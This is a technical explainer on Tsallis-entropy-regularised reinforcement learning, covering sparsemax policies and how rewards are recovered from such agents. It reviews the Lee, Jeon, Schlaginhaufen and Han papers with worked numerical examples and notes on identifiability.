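The agent uses the third action only if λ is above 3.5. At λ = 4, the three actions have probabilities 0.54, 0.42 and 0.04. If λ is 0.5 or less, the agent always takes the best action, whereas a softmax agent with λ = 0.5 takes it only 72% of the time. Martins and Astudillo note that sparsemax reaches its zero-temperature limit at a temperature above zero.

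The zeros also have a geometric explanation. Completing the square in the agent's objective gives −(λ/2) Σ (p(a) − Q(s,a)/λ)² plus a constant, so sparsemax picks the probability distribution closest to the point Q/λ. The distributions over three actions form a triangle. The point (1, 0.5, −1) lies outside it, and the nearest point of the triangle is on an edge, where the third probability is zero.

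The state's value is V(s) = μ + (λ/2)(1 + Σ π(a|s)²), or 1.06 in this example. Lee and colleagues prove that, for n actions, V(s) is never below the largest Q-value and never more than λ(n − 1)/(2n) above it. It therefore approximates the largest Q-value more closely than the softmax agent's value does, which can be λ log n above it.

### The policy for q = 1/2

With q = 1/2 and k = 1, the formula becomes

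π(a|s) = λ²/(μ − Q(s,a))².

The best action's probability is between 1/n and 1, so μ exceeds the highest Q-value by between λ and λ√n. For the three Q-values above, μ is 2.29, and the probabilities are 0.60, 0.31 and 0.09.

Every action has a positive probability, because μ − Q(s,a) is always finite. If an action's value is below the best action's by a large amount D, its probability is roughly (λ/D)². Multiplying D by ten therefore divides the probability by about 100, while a softmax agent's probability falls exponentially with D.

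Jeon and colleagues list q = 1, 2 and ∞ as the only indices with a known closed-form relation between the Q-values and the optimal policy. (As q goes to infinity with k fixed, the bonus disappears and the agent takes the best action.) But at q = 3/2, the probabilities are squares of linear functions of μ, so we can find μ by solving a quadratic equation once we know which actions the agent uses.

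### One state, four entropies

The table compares the policies for Q-values of 1, 0.5 and −1 with λ = 1. The last two columns split the state's value into the average Q-value of the chosen action and the current entropy bonus.

| Entropy | Best action | Middle action | Worst action | Average Q-value | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 1/2, k = 1 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 1.27 |
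| Shannon | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Tsallis, q = 3/2, k = 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Tsallis, q = 2, k = 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.19 |

The first two rows are so similar that an observer would need a lot of data to tell them apart. The difference is much clearer when the worst action is nearly as good as the others or far worse. Here is the worst action's probability as its Q-value changes.

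| Q-value of the third action | Tsallis, q = 1/2 | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 25% | 10% |
| −1 | 9% | 8% | 0 |
| −10 | 0.7% | 0.001% | 0 |
| −100 | 0.01% | less than 10^−40 % | 0 |

An observer who assumes a softmax policy and sees someone make a terrible choice once in 10,000 times has to conclude that the choice's Q-value wasn't so far below the best. Under Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2, the same frequency is compatible with a Q-value about 100 below the best.

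The third action's Q-value also affects how often a sparsemax agent takes the first action relative to the second. Raising it from −1 to 0.4 changes the first two probabilities from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.70 and 0.20, so their ratio rises from 3 to 3.5 while their difference stays at 0.5. A softmax agent takes the first action 1.65 times as often as the second, whatever the third action's Q-value.

The same λ produces different amounts of randomness under different entropies. In the lift with the better view, heading for floor B has a Q-value 1.386 higher than heading for A under every entropy, since both floors lead to the same future bonuses. With λ = 1, the agent heads for B 80% of the time with Shannon entropy, 84% with q = 1/2 and always with q = 2. The q = 2 (sparsemax) agent needs λ = 2.31 to head for B 80% of the time.

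### Why zeros appear only when q is above 1

Suppose an agent always takes the best action and considers moving a probability of 0.0001 to an action whose Q-value is 5 lower. This would reduce expected reward by 0.0005. It would increase the Shannon entropy by about 0.0010, the Tsallis entropy with q = 1/2 by about 0.0199, and the Tsallis entropy with q = 2 by about 0.0001. With λ = 1, the agent should therefore make the change under the first two entropies but not the third.

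A smaller change doesn't help the third agent. Moving a very small probability ε lowers the expected reward by 5ε and, with q = 2, raises the entropy term by only about ε, so the agent always ends up worse off. The entropy gain is about ε(1 + log(1/ε)) with Shannon entropy and about 2√ε with q = 1/2. Divided by ε, both gains grow without limit as ε shrinks, so they eventually exceed any fixed loss of reward per unit of probability.

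The general condition is that the regulariser is steep, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define as having a gradient that becomes infinite as the policy approaches any distribution that gives some action zero probability. The slope of the Tsallis bonus with respect to p(a) is λkq p(a)^(q−1)/(1 − q). As p(a) goes to zero, this slope becomes infinite if q is below 1 but goes to zero if q is above 1. At q = 1 the slope is −λ(1 + log p(a)), which also becomes infinite. Tsallis entropy is therefore steep for q ≤ 1. With a steep regulariser, an observer will eventually see every action in any state that the agent keeps visiting.

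When q is above 1, the policy can give some actions probability zero, but it doesn't always, as the example with λ = 4 shows. If k = 1/q, an action has probability zero whenever its Q-value is at least λ/(q − 1) below the best one. This follows from the policy formula, since the best action's probability can't be more than one. The cut-off distance is λ for q = 2, 2λ for q = 3/2 and 100λ for q = 1.01, and it grows without bound as q approaches 1. An action within this distance can also have probability zero if enough other actions have higher Q-values. In the example, the third action has positive probability only if its Q-value is above 0.25 with q = 2, or above −0.64 with q = 3/2.

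The index also affects how an action's probability reaches zero. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) points out that sparsemax is piecewise linear, while other indices produce curves. With q = 3/2, the probability is proportional to the square of the action's distance above the threshold, so it approaches zero gradually instead of reaching it at a sharp corner.

### The case for sparse policies

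Lee and colleagues wanted a policy that keeps several good actions available. Their example is a self-driving car that knows several equally good routes and can switch if an accident blocks one. A model of expert behaviour needs this flexibility too, because experts often make different decisions in the same situation. A softmax policy provides this flexibility, but it also gives poor actions small probabilities that add up.

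Suppose one action has a Q-value of 3, all the others have 0, and λ = 1. A softmax agent takes the best action 69% of the time when there are ten actions and 17% of the time when there are 100. For an agent with q = 1/2, these figures are 53% and 2%. A sparsemax agent always takes the best action in both cases.

To measure the cost of this randomness, Lee and colleagues compare the reward that each agent collects, leaving out the bonuses, with that of an ordinary optimal agent. The sparsemax agent loses at most λ(n − 1)/(2n(1 − γ)) when there are n actions, and the softmax agent at most λ log n/(1 − γ). Geist and colleagues later proved a general version, in which the loss is at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of Ω, divided by 1 − γ. Applying it to q = 1/2 gives a bound of 2λ(√n − 1)/(1 − γ). For λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the three bounds are:

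| Number of actions | Tsallis, q = 2 | Shannon | Tsallis, q = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 23 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 69 | 612 |

Lee and colleagues prove a smaller upper bound on the loss for a sparsemax agent than for a softmax agent. They claim to have proved that the loss itself is strictly smaller, but this doesn't follow from the bounds. The comparison also uses the same λ for both agents, and a softmax agent could reduce its loss by using a smaller λ.

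They also tested the bounds in a simulation of a unicycle that has to reach one point and avoid another. As they divided the range of possible movements into more actions, the sparsemax agent's loss levelled off, while the softmax agent's grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of actions. Both losses stayed below their bounds.

If the reward and the motion change smoothly with the action in a problem like this, the softmax agent's loss levels off as the grid gets finer. This is because its policy approaches a fixed probability density over the range of movements. Under sparsemax, a finer grid adds more actions that are nearly as good as the best one, which raises the threshold, so the agent concentrates on movements closer and closer to the best. An observer who assumes sparsemax with a given λ will therefore predict more precise behaviour just by using a finer grid.

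In a version with 25 actions, Lee and colleagues measured the share of actions each agent used. As λ rose from 0.1 to 100, this share rose from 24% to 99% for the sparsemax agent and from 79% to 100% for the softmax agent. An exact softmax gives every action a nonzero probability, so at λ = 0.1 some of the probabilities were presumably too small to be counted.

In the remaining experiments, Lee and colleagues trained agents on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and moving a robot arm to a target. They compared 27 versions of deep Q-learning, which estimates Q-values with a neural network. The versions combined three exploration methods (sparsemax, softmax and ε-greedy), three rules for updating the Q-values and three temperatures. The ε-greedy method usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but sometimes picks one at random.

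On the pendulum task, four of the five best versions explored with sparsemax and one with softmax, and the sparsemax versions needed fewer attempts to reach a nearly perfect score. On the arm task, sparsemax did slightly better than ε-greedy, and none of the top five versions used softmax. Each result is an average of only three runs, so small differences between the best versions could be due to chance. The experiments support sparsemax as a way to train an agent with many possible actions, but they don't test whether people or other observed agents choose this way.

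## How is a reward recovered from a Tsallis-regularised agent?

Suppose an observer knows a Tsallis-regularised agent's policy exactly, along with the transition probabilities, γ, λ, q and k. If the agent gives every action positive probability, the first-order condition holds for every action. Rearranging it gives

Q(s,a) − μ(s) = λkq π(a|s)^(q−1)/(q − 1).

The observer can calculate the right-hand side. (For an action with probability zero, the condition only sets an upper limit on the Q-value.) Averaging this equation over the agent's choices and adding the current entropy bonus gives the value of the state:

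V(s) = μ(s) + λk/(q − 1) + λk Σ π(b|s)^q, summed over actions b.

Subtracting V from Q removes the unknown μ and leaves the advantage of each action,

A(s,a) = λk [ (q π(a|s)^(q−1) − 1)/(q − 1) − Σ π(b|s)^q ].

Since Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + γE[V(s')], the reward must have the form

r(s,a) = A(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

This is the Shannon formula with A(s,a) in place of λ log π(a|s), and A approaches λk log π as q approaches 1. The function v is free again, so the observer recovers the reward only up to potential shaping. The methods for choosing v, such as assuming a known reward for one action, also carry over. Writing p(a) for π(a|s), the advantages are:

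| Entropy | Advantage of action a |
|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 1/2, k = 1 | λ(2 − 1/√p(a) − Σ √p(b)) |
| Shannon | λ log p(a) |
| Tsallis, q = 2, k = 1/2 | λ(p(a) − ½ − ½ Σ p(b)²) |

Much of the work on sparse policies uses q = 2. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) instead use q = 1/2, which they note is common in research on bandits (problems with a single state).

Two papers appear to disagree about how general this result is. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends its results to any strongly convex regulariser. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ambiguity can be larger than potential shaping under sparse Tsallis entropy. The extra ambiguity comes from actions with probability zero. When the agent gives every action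 positive probability, the first-order condition is an equality throughout and potential shaping is the only ambiguity.

### What the choice of entropy does to the answer

In the lift with the better view, the agent heads for floor B with probability 0.8 from either floor. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this policy leads to three different answers.

| Assumed entropy | Advantage of heading for A | Advantage of heading for B | Extra reward per step in B, if only the floor matters |
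|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | −1.58 | −0.46 | 1.24 |
| Shannon | −1.61 | −0.22 | 1.54 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | −0.64 | −0.04 | 0.67 |

Here the policy determines only one gap between Q-values, so changing the assumed entropy just rescales the inferred gap, as changing λ does. An observer who assumes q = 2 with λ = 2.31 also concludes that B is worth 1.54 more.

With more actions, changing λ can't correct for using the wrong entropy. Suppose an agent takes four actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The table shows how far each action's Q-value is below the highest when λ = 1.

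| Assumed entropy | Probability 0.1 | Probability 0.2 | Probability 0.3 | Probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, q = 1/2 | 1.58 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Shannon | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Tsallis, q = 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

An action's value is linear in its probability when q = 2 and linear in the logarithm of its probability under Shannon entropy. The gap in value between the best and worst actions is 3 times the gap between the best and second-best when q = 2, 4.8 times under Shannon entropy and 6.5 times when q = 1/2. Changing λ doesn't alter these ratios.

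The index also determines how much an error in the estimated policy affects the estimated reward. Suppose an agent takes one of two actions 1% of the time, and an observer estimates this frequency from 1,000 visits. The standard error of the estimated gap between the Q-values is then 0.6% of the gap if q = 2, 7% for Shannon entropy and 18% if q = 1/2. When q is small, the estimated reward depends heavily on rare actions, for which the observer has the least data.

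### A formula for any regulariser

Geist and colleagues had proposed a general recipe for the inverse problem. The observer finds Q-values for which the policy π_E of the demonstrator, often called the expert, is optimal in each state, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to get a reward. Jeon and colleagues point out two obstacles. The recipe requires the transition probabilities and also an explicit relation between the Q-values and the policy, which is unavailable for most regularisers.

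Their solution removes both obstacles. Let Ω'(s,a) be the derivative of the regulariser Ω with respect to the probability of action a, calculated at the expert's policy. These derivatives are themselves a suitable set of Q-values, because they satisfy the first-order condition with μ = 0. Potential shaping then cancels the term for the next state. The result is their Lemma 1, which states that the following reward makes π_E optimal:

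t(s,a) = Ω'(s,a) − Σ π_E(b|s) Ω'(s,b) + Ω(π_E(·|s)), summed over actions b.

For Tsallis entropy this is the advantage A(s,a), so Lemma 1 gives the reward with v = 0. The observer needs only the policy, the regulariser and its gradient. For example, with q = 2 and k = 1/2, Ω'(s,a) is λπ_E(a|s), and the other two terms sum to −λ(½ + ½ Σ π_E(b|s)²).

Jeon and colleagues prove that this reward works by comparing Ω with its tangent at the expert's policy. The gap between them is the Bregman divergence,

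D(π‖π_E) = Ω(π) − Ω(π_E) − Σ Ω'(s,a)(π(a|s) − π_E(a|s)).

A strictly convex function lies above its tangent everywhere except at the point of contact, so this gap is positive unless π = π_E. The proof then takes three steps:

1. In state s, an agent with policy π and reward t collects Σ π(a|s) t(s,a) − Ω(π) on average.
2. Substituting the definition of t turns this into −D(π‖π_E).
3. The agent's whole return is therefore minus the discounted sum of its divergences from the expert in the states it visits. The return can't exceed zero, and copying the expert achieves zero.

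For Shannon entropy, the divergence is λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For q = 2 with k = 1/2, it is λ/2 times the sum of squared differences between the probabilities. In the lift, the q = 2 reward is −0.64 for heading for A and −0.04 for heading for B. An agent that always heads for B collects −0.04 per step and no bonus. An agent that chooses evenly collects −0.34 in reward and 0.25 in bonus, or −0.09 in total. The expert's own policy collects −0.16 in reward and 0.16 in bonus, or zero in total.

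The divergence also has a version for occupancy measures. Jeon and colleagues average Ω over the states that a policy visits, treat the result as a function of the occupancy measure, and show that its gradient is again t. Maximising this reward also minimises a divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, provided that the averaged function is strictly convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that it is strictly convex whenever Ω is, which Jeon and colleagues had thought might not hold.

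Lemma 1 and potential shaping give many rewards that fit, but Jeon and colleagues don't prove that these are the only ones. One of the two versions of their shaping lemma mistakenly omits the factor γ, and without it the added reward can change the optimal policy.

### Learning the reward from samples

Regularised adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (RAIRL) is Jeon and colleagues' practical algorithm, which generalises AIRL from Shannon entropy to other regularisers. It trains a reward r and a learner's policy π together. The discriminator gives a state-action pair the following probability of coming from the expert:

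1/(1 + exp(t(s,a;π) − r(s,a))),

where t(s,a;π) is the reward from Lemma 1 for the learner's current policy. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Record the learner's behaviour under its current policy.
2. Adjust r so that the discriminator separates the expert's pairs from the learner's as well as possible.
3. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning with reward r and regulariser Ω.

If step 2 finds the best possible r, then r = t(s,a;π) + log(d_E/d), where d_E and d are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner visit the state-action pair (s,a). If the expert visits a pair twice as often as the learner, the pair's reward is log 2 ≈ 0.69 higher than the reward that would make the learner's current behaviour optimal. Once the learner copies the expert perfectly, the logarithm is zero and r is the reward from Lemma 1.

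Jeon and colleagues describe step 3 as reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two occupancy measures while keeping the new policy close to the old one. Their equation is exact only at the old policy, because it omits a term that rewards the learner for moving its occupancy measure away from the old policy's. This term and its gradient are zero at the old policy, so the description is accurate for small updates but not for large ones.

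They also compare two forms for r. The unstructured model is an ordinary neural network that outputs a number for each state and action. The density-based model contains a second policy network. It applies the inversion formula to that network's output and adds a separate term for each state, so its rewards have the right form from the start.

### Gaussian policies

In robot control the actions are continuous, and the sum Σ π(b|s)^q in the formula becomes an integral. For most policies it has no simple expression. For a normal distribution with independent components and standard deviations σ₁, σ₂, …, Jeon and colleagues derive the exact value, which is a product with one factor for each component:

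(2.507σ_i)^(1−q)/√q.

With a single action dimension, q = 2 and k = 1/2, the reward is λ(p(a|s) − 0.5 − 0.141/σ), where p is the probability density. Plotted against the action, this reward is a bell curve that peaks at the expert's average action and levels off far from it. The Shannon reward for the same expert is a parabola that peaks at the same action but keeps falling as actions become more unusual.

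Jeon and colleagues also derive the Bregman divergence between two normal distributions and plot it for an expert with a standard deviation of about 0.05. As q rises from 1 to 2, the region of low divergence around the expert shrinks, so they conclude that a learner must match the expert's mean and spread more closely. But the divergence for q = 2 also levels off. When the standard deviations are equal, it reaches 63% of its maximum with the means two standard deviations apart and 98% with them four apart. Beyond that, moving the learner's mean towards the expert's hardly reduces the divergence. The Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the square of the distance between the means, so it is much more useful for guiding a distant learner.

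### Reward recovery and imitation in the RAIRL experiments

The first experiment has one state and four actions. One expert chooses the actions with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the other chooses them with probabilities 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3. Under the settings Jeon and colleagues list for Tsallis entropy (q = 2, k = 1, λ = 5), Lemma 1 gives the first expert's actions rewards of −5.5, −4.5, −3.5 and −2.5. Both reward models recovered the correct values for this expert under all five regularisers tested.

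For the second expert, the formula gives −7.78 for each unused action, −4.44 for the third action and −1.11 for the fourth. The unstructured model got the unused actions wrong because the learner had stopped trying them by the end of training. The density-based model got them right because the formula is built into it, not because it had evidence about those actions. Any reward below −7.78 would explain their absence equally well.

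The second experiment, Bermuda World, is a better test of the reward. An agent starts on a line and moves across a plane in one of eight directions. The expert heads for one of three targets and strongly favours the nearest. Jeon and colleagues learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations, used it to train new, randomly initialised agents, and measured the average Bregman divergence between their policies and the expert's.

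Both reward models had led to similar imitation in the original training, but new agents came closer to the expert when trained with the density-based reward. Values of λ above 1 also gave better rewards. The lowest divergences were about the same as those of behaviour cloning, so in this task the method produced a reusable reward but had no clear advantage in imitation. The expert's policy is a fixed formula based on distances to the targets, so there was no original reward to compare with the learned one.

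The third experiment used four simulated robots (Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant), 100 demonstrations for each, and q = 1, 1.5 or 2. Each result is an average of five runs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Score of the learner during training | Expert level for all q on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, but not on Ant within two million steps |
| Divergence from the expert during training | Lowest for q = 2 and highest for q = 1 in most cases |
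| Divergence of new agents trained on the learned reward | Did not fall properly |

The first two rows measure imitation. The advantage of q = 2 in the second row held even when Jeon and colleagues measured the divergence with a different index. The method failed in the third row, which measures the reward.

Jeon and colleagues suspect that the failure comes from using probability densities, which have no upper limit and make training noisy. An expert with a standard deviation of 0.05 has a peak density of 8 in one dimension but about 258,000 in six. Their low temperatures may also have contributed. With λ at 0.0001 or less, many of the reward differences in the formula are tiny, at least for Shannon entropy. A 1% error in the ratio of visit frequencies would change the learned reward by 0.01, enough to hide a difference of 0.001.

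### Feature matching with Tsallis entropy

In *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, Lee, Choi and Oh (2018) follow Ziebart in having the observer look for the policy with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's expected feature totals. They use the discounted Tsallis entropy with q = 2 and k = 1/2 instead of Shannon entropy.

When the problem is written in terms of the occupancy measure, the feature totals are linear and the entropy is strictly concave, so the standard conditions for a constrained optimum are necessary and sufficient. Those conditions are the Bellman equations of a sparsemax agent with reward θ·φ(s,a), where θ contains the Lagrange multipliers for the feature totals. The values V(s) are the multipliers for the constraints that keep the occupancy measure consistent with the transition probabilities.

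The only change to the feature-matching algorithm is therefore that it calculates a sparsemax policy instead of a softmax one. In the lift example, the observer again assumes that A earns nothing and B earns θ per step. With λ = 1 and a step size of 0.3, the weight goes from 0 to 0.81, then 0.64, then 0.67, and settles at 0.667, the same value the inversion formula gives.

With Tsallis entropy, the difference in feature counts is the gradient of the min-max loss and no longer that of the likelihood. The min-max loss is the amount by which the expert falls short of the best possible return, including bonuses. The distinction matters for sparse policies because if the expert even once takes an action to which the model gives probability zero, the likelihood is zero but the min-max loss is still finite. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that the min-max problem remains valid for any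 convex regulariser. If some reward explains the expert, the solutions of the min-max problem are exactly the rewards for which the expert is optimal.

Lee and colleagues also adapt Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's forecasting guarantee. They replace its logarithmic penalty, −log p(a), with the Brier score, which they define as

½ Σ (1[b = a] − p(b))², summed over actions b,

where a is the action that occurs, p(b) is the forecast probability of action b, and 1[b = a] is 1 for the action that occurs and 0 for the others. The maximum Tsallis entropy policy minimises the worst-case expected score over all true policies with the right feature totals.

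The inversion formula contains the same two penalties. With λ = 1 and v = 0, the Shannon reward log p(a) is minus the logarithmic penalty, and the q = 2 reward is minus the Brier score. In the lift example, a forecaster who gives B a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if the agent heads for B and 0.64 if it heads for A, and the corresponding rewards are −0.04 and −0.64. The Brier score never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so one very improbable action can dominate a Shannon estimate but not one with q = 2.

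### Mixtures of actions

For continuous actions, Lee and colleagues model the policy as a weighted mixture of normal distributions, with a neural network producing the weights, means and spreads. They call the model a sparse mixture density network because the mixture weights come from a sparsemax, which can set some of them to zero. Every normal distribution gives all actions a positive density, so the policy isn't sparse in the earlier sense.

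The Tsallis entropy of such a mixture has an exact formula. Its main term adds up the overlaps between all pairs of components, so the bonus is larger when the components are further apart and overlap less. If two one-dimensional components have the same standard deviation, their overlap at a distance of four standard deviations is already less than 2% of its value when they coincide, so moving them further apart adds almost nothing. Lee and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they describe the entropy as proportional to the distance between the means. The Shannon entropy of a mixture has no exact formula, so software has to estimate it from samples.

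Their full algorithm trains this network against a GAIL discriminator, with Tsallis entropy as the bonus. They compare it with behaviour cloning, GAIL with a single normal distribution, and "soft GAIL", which uses a mixture with softmax weights and an estimate of Shannon entropy.

In the first test, a point moves among four goals and four places to avoid, and the algorithms learn from 300 demonstrations. The new method and soft GAIL earned similar returns, because an agent can score well by always going to the same goal. But the new method learned to head for all the goals in the demonstrations, while soft GAIL's components tended to collapse onto each other.

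The second test used HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Reacher and Ant, with 4 to 25 demonstrations and three runs per setting. As the number of demonstrations grew, the new method had the highest average return on every task except Walker2d, where it roughly tied with soft GAIL. On Reacher, where behaviour cloning beat GAIL, the new method was best for every number of demonstrations.

All of these results concern imitation. Like GAIL, the algorithm doesn't return a reward that another agent could use. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from Tsallis entropy itself, because it also changes the mixture weights and only the Tsallis version has an exact bonus.

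### Smaller steps towards the expert

Early in adversarial training, the estimate of the expert's policy is noisy, and a reward based on it can send the learner in the wrong direction. Han, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation via Mirror Descent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, move the target only part of the way at each iteration. The next target is the policy π that minimises

η D(π‖estimated expert) + (1 − η) D(π‖current learner),

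and Lemma 1 turns this target into a reward. The step size η controls how far the target moves. Suppose the learner takes an action half the time, the estimate for the expert is 90%, and η = 0.25. With q = 2 and two actions, the target is the ordinary weighted average, 60%. With Shannon entropy the same average applies to the log-odds, and the target is 63%.

Han and colleagues prove that if the estimates keep fluctuating, the step sizes must shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. With η = 4/(t + 1) at iteration t, the expected divergence from the long-run target falls in proportion to 1/t. That target is the expert's policy only if the gradients of Ω at the estimated policies average to its gradient at the expert's policy.

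The new method was compared with RAIRL on bandit problems with only 16 samples at a time. The measure was the final divergence from the expert, multiplied by the number of actions. With q = 2 and 1,000 actions, this was 0.55 for RAIRL and 0.24 for the new method. With 10,000 actions, the figures were 4.95 and 4.21, a difference well within the variation between runs. On simulated robots, the new method had a higher average score in 30 of 32 settings. It also performed better with noisy demonstrations. On Walker2d with q = 2 and the larger amount of noise, it scored 3,094 on average and RAIRL scored 2,435, although both scores varied widely between runs.

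These figures measure how well the learner imitates the expert. The reward the algorithm returns also includes a discriminator's output for each state, which Han and colleagues acknowledge as an impurity. Training new agents on that reward, as Jeon and colleagues did with theirs, would test whether the smaller steps improve the reward as well as the imitation.

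## What is lost when the agent never takes some actions?

The formula for recovering a reward from a Tsallis-regularised agent rests on the first-order condition, which is an equation only for actions that the agent uses. Suppose the index q is above 1 and the agent never takes action a in state s. Moving a small probability ε to a from an action in use would change the agent's objective by about ε(Q(s,a) − μ(s)), where μ(s) is the threshold in that state. Since the agent doesn't make this change, it can't be an improvement, so

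Q(s,a) ≤ μ(s).

The sparsemax agent with Q-values of 1, 0.5 and −1 and λ = 1 chooses its actions with probabilities 0.75, 0.25 and 0. An observer who knows λ can infer from the first two probabilities that the first action is worth 0.5 more than the second. If the first Q-value is 1, the threshold is 0.25, and the third Q-value can be anything up to that threshold. The agent would behave the same way if the third Q-value were 0.2 or −1,000.

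From the zero probability, the observer can still infer that the third action is at least 0.75 worse than the best one. If an ordinary optimal agent avoided the third action, the observer could infer only that it was no better than the best one. The observer could work out the exact difference from a softmax agent's behaviour.

### The full set of consistent rewards

Let A(s,a) be the advantage that the Tsallis formula gives, with π(a|s) = 0 for the unused actions. The rewards that explain the policy, in an MDP where the agent visits every state, are

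r(s,a) = A(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s')] − c(s,a),

where v is any function of the state, c(s,a) is zero for every action in use, and c(s,a) can be any nonnegative number for an unused action. The proof has two parts:

1. For an unused action, the formula gives A(s,a) = μ(s) − V(s). The inequality therefore says that the true advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), is at most A(s,a), and c(s,a) is the difference. So every consistent reward has this form.
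2. Conversely, choose any v and any allowed c, and set Q(s,a) = A(s,a) + v(s) − c(s,a). The observed policy then satisfies the first-order condition for the actions in use and the inequality for the others. Since c affects only actions with probability zero, the value of each state is v(s), as the Bellman equation requires.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved a general version in 2023 for any convex regulariser. They describe the possible reductions c as a cone, a set that contains all sums and positive multiples of its members. The cone arises because probabilities can't be negative. Once the probability of an action is zero, disliking the action more can't lower it further, so the agent's behaviour doesn't show how strong the dislike is.

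In the earlier example with 10 states and 5 actions, the set of consistent rewards had 10 dimensions for a softmax agent and 50 for an ordinary optimal one. If a sparsemax agent uses two actions in each state, the 30 unused state-action pairs raise the number of dimensions from 10 to 40.

An observer can still compare policies that use only the actions the agent takes, because the difference between their returns is the same under every consistent reward. Policies that take unused actions are harder to judge because this difference can vary. In the one-state example, always taking the third action earns 2 less reward per step than always taking the first, but under other consistent rewards the difference could be 0.75 or 1,000.

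### Which of these rewards an algorithm returns

Jeon and colleagues' Lemma 1 sets every c(s,a) to zero. In the example, this gives rewards of −0.06, −0.56 and −0.81. Adding 1.06 to each gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the unused action gets 0.25, the highest value that the behaviour allows, instead of its true value of −1. After allowing for potential shaping, this reward is never too low for any action, so it never exaggerates how much worse another policy is than the agent's own. It may badly understate this gap, which matters if someone uses the reward to judge or train a system that tries new actions.

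Feature matching can return a different answer. In the lift with the better view, a sparsemax agent with λ = 1 always heads for floor B. If θ is the extra reward per step on floor B, an observer who knows that only the floor matters can infer that 0.9θ ≥ 1, so θ is at least 1.11. The min-max loss is zero for every such θ.

Starting from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.3, the algorithm jumps to 1.35 and stops there, because the model's feature count matches the demonstrator's. With a step size of 0.1, it approaches 1.11 instead. If it starts at 5, it stays at 5. The demonstrations support only the lower limit on θ, so the value the algorithm returns also depends on its starting point and step size.

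### Why a steep regulariser prevents the loss

With a steep regulariser, whose gradient becomes infinite as any action's probability goes to zero, the agent uses every action. When the regulariser is also a sum of separate terms, one for each action, as Shannon and Tsallis entropy are, this happens because a small enough probability raises the bonus by more than it lowers the reward, as explained earlier. Since the agent uses every action, the first-order condition is an equation for each one, so c is zero everywhere and only potential shaping remains.

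Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove, for steep regularisers in general, that no reward makes a policy optimal if the policy gives some action zero probability. A reward can make a policy optimal only by supplying a supporting slope of the regulariser at that policy, meaning the slope of a plane that touches the regulariser there and stays below it elsewhere. A steep convex regulariser has no such slope at a policy that never takes some action.

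Without steepness, the agent's behaviour is not guaranteed to identify the reward up to potential shaping. If the regulariser is a sum of separate terms, one per action, and the term for some action has a finite slope at zero, the agent stops taking that action once its Q-value is low enough. Lowering the Q-value further doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so some rewards cannot be identified up to potential shaping. Among Tsallis entropies, only those with q ≤ 1 guarantee that the reward can be identified to this extent.

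An agent with q above 1 may still use every action. With λ = 4, the sparsemax agent in the example has probabilities of 0.542, 0.417 and 0.042. The first and third differ by 0.5, and multiplying this by λ gives 2, the true difference between their Q-values, so nothing is lost compared with a softmax agent. An observer who knows the policy exactly can check for zeros directly and doesn't need a steep regulariser.

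### Does strong convexity do the same job?

In an appendix, *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its results from Shannon entropy to every strongly convex, differentiable regulariser Ω. Its argument runs as follows:

1. The optimal policy is the gradient of the convex conjugate Ω*, evaluated at the Q-values.
2. Subtracting v(s) from every Q-value in a state doesn't change the policy.
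3. The gradient of Ω is the inverse of the gradient of Ω*, so Ω'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − v(s), where Ω'(s,a) is the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of action a.

Rearranging the last equation gives the Shannon inversion formula with Ω'(s,a) in place of λ log π(a|s). The paper concludes that a different regulariser changes the recovered reward but not the conditions under which the reward is identifiable.

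The third step needs two corrections. Even if the agent uses every action, the policy determines the Q-values only up to a constant in each state, as the second step implies. The correct equation is Ω'(s,a) = Q(s,a) − μ(s), where μ(s) is generally not the value of the state. With Shannon entropy, μ(s) and the value differ by λ in every state, which is harmless because adding a constant to all rewards doesn't affect behaviour. With q = 2, the difference depends on how random the policy is in that state.

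Suppose a sparsemax agent in a lift, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, heads for B with probability 0.8 from A and 0.5 from B. Using Ω'(s,a) directly as the reward (v = 0) gives 0.8 for heading for B from A, 0.2 for the other action in A, and 0.5 for each action in B. An agent with this reward would head for B with probability 0.77 from A and 0.47 from B, so the reward doesn't quite explain the behaviour. The state-by-state terms in Jeon and colleagues' Lemma 1 correct the mismatch.

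This correction changes only quantities that the observer can calculate from the policy. The unknown values enter the equations as before, so the paper's conclusion about identifiability holds for policies that use every action.

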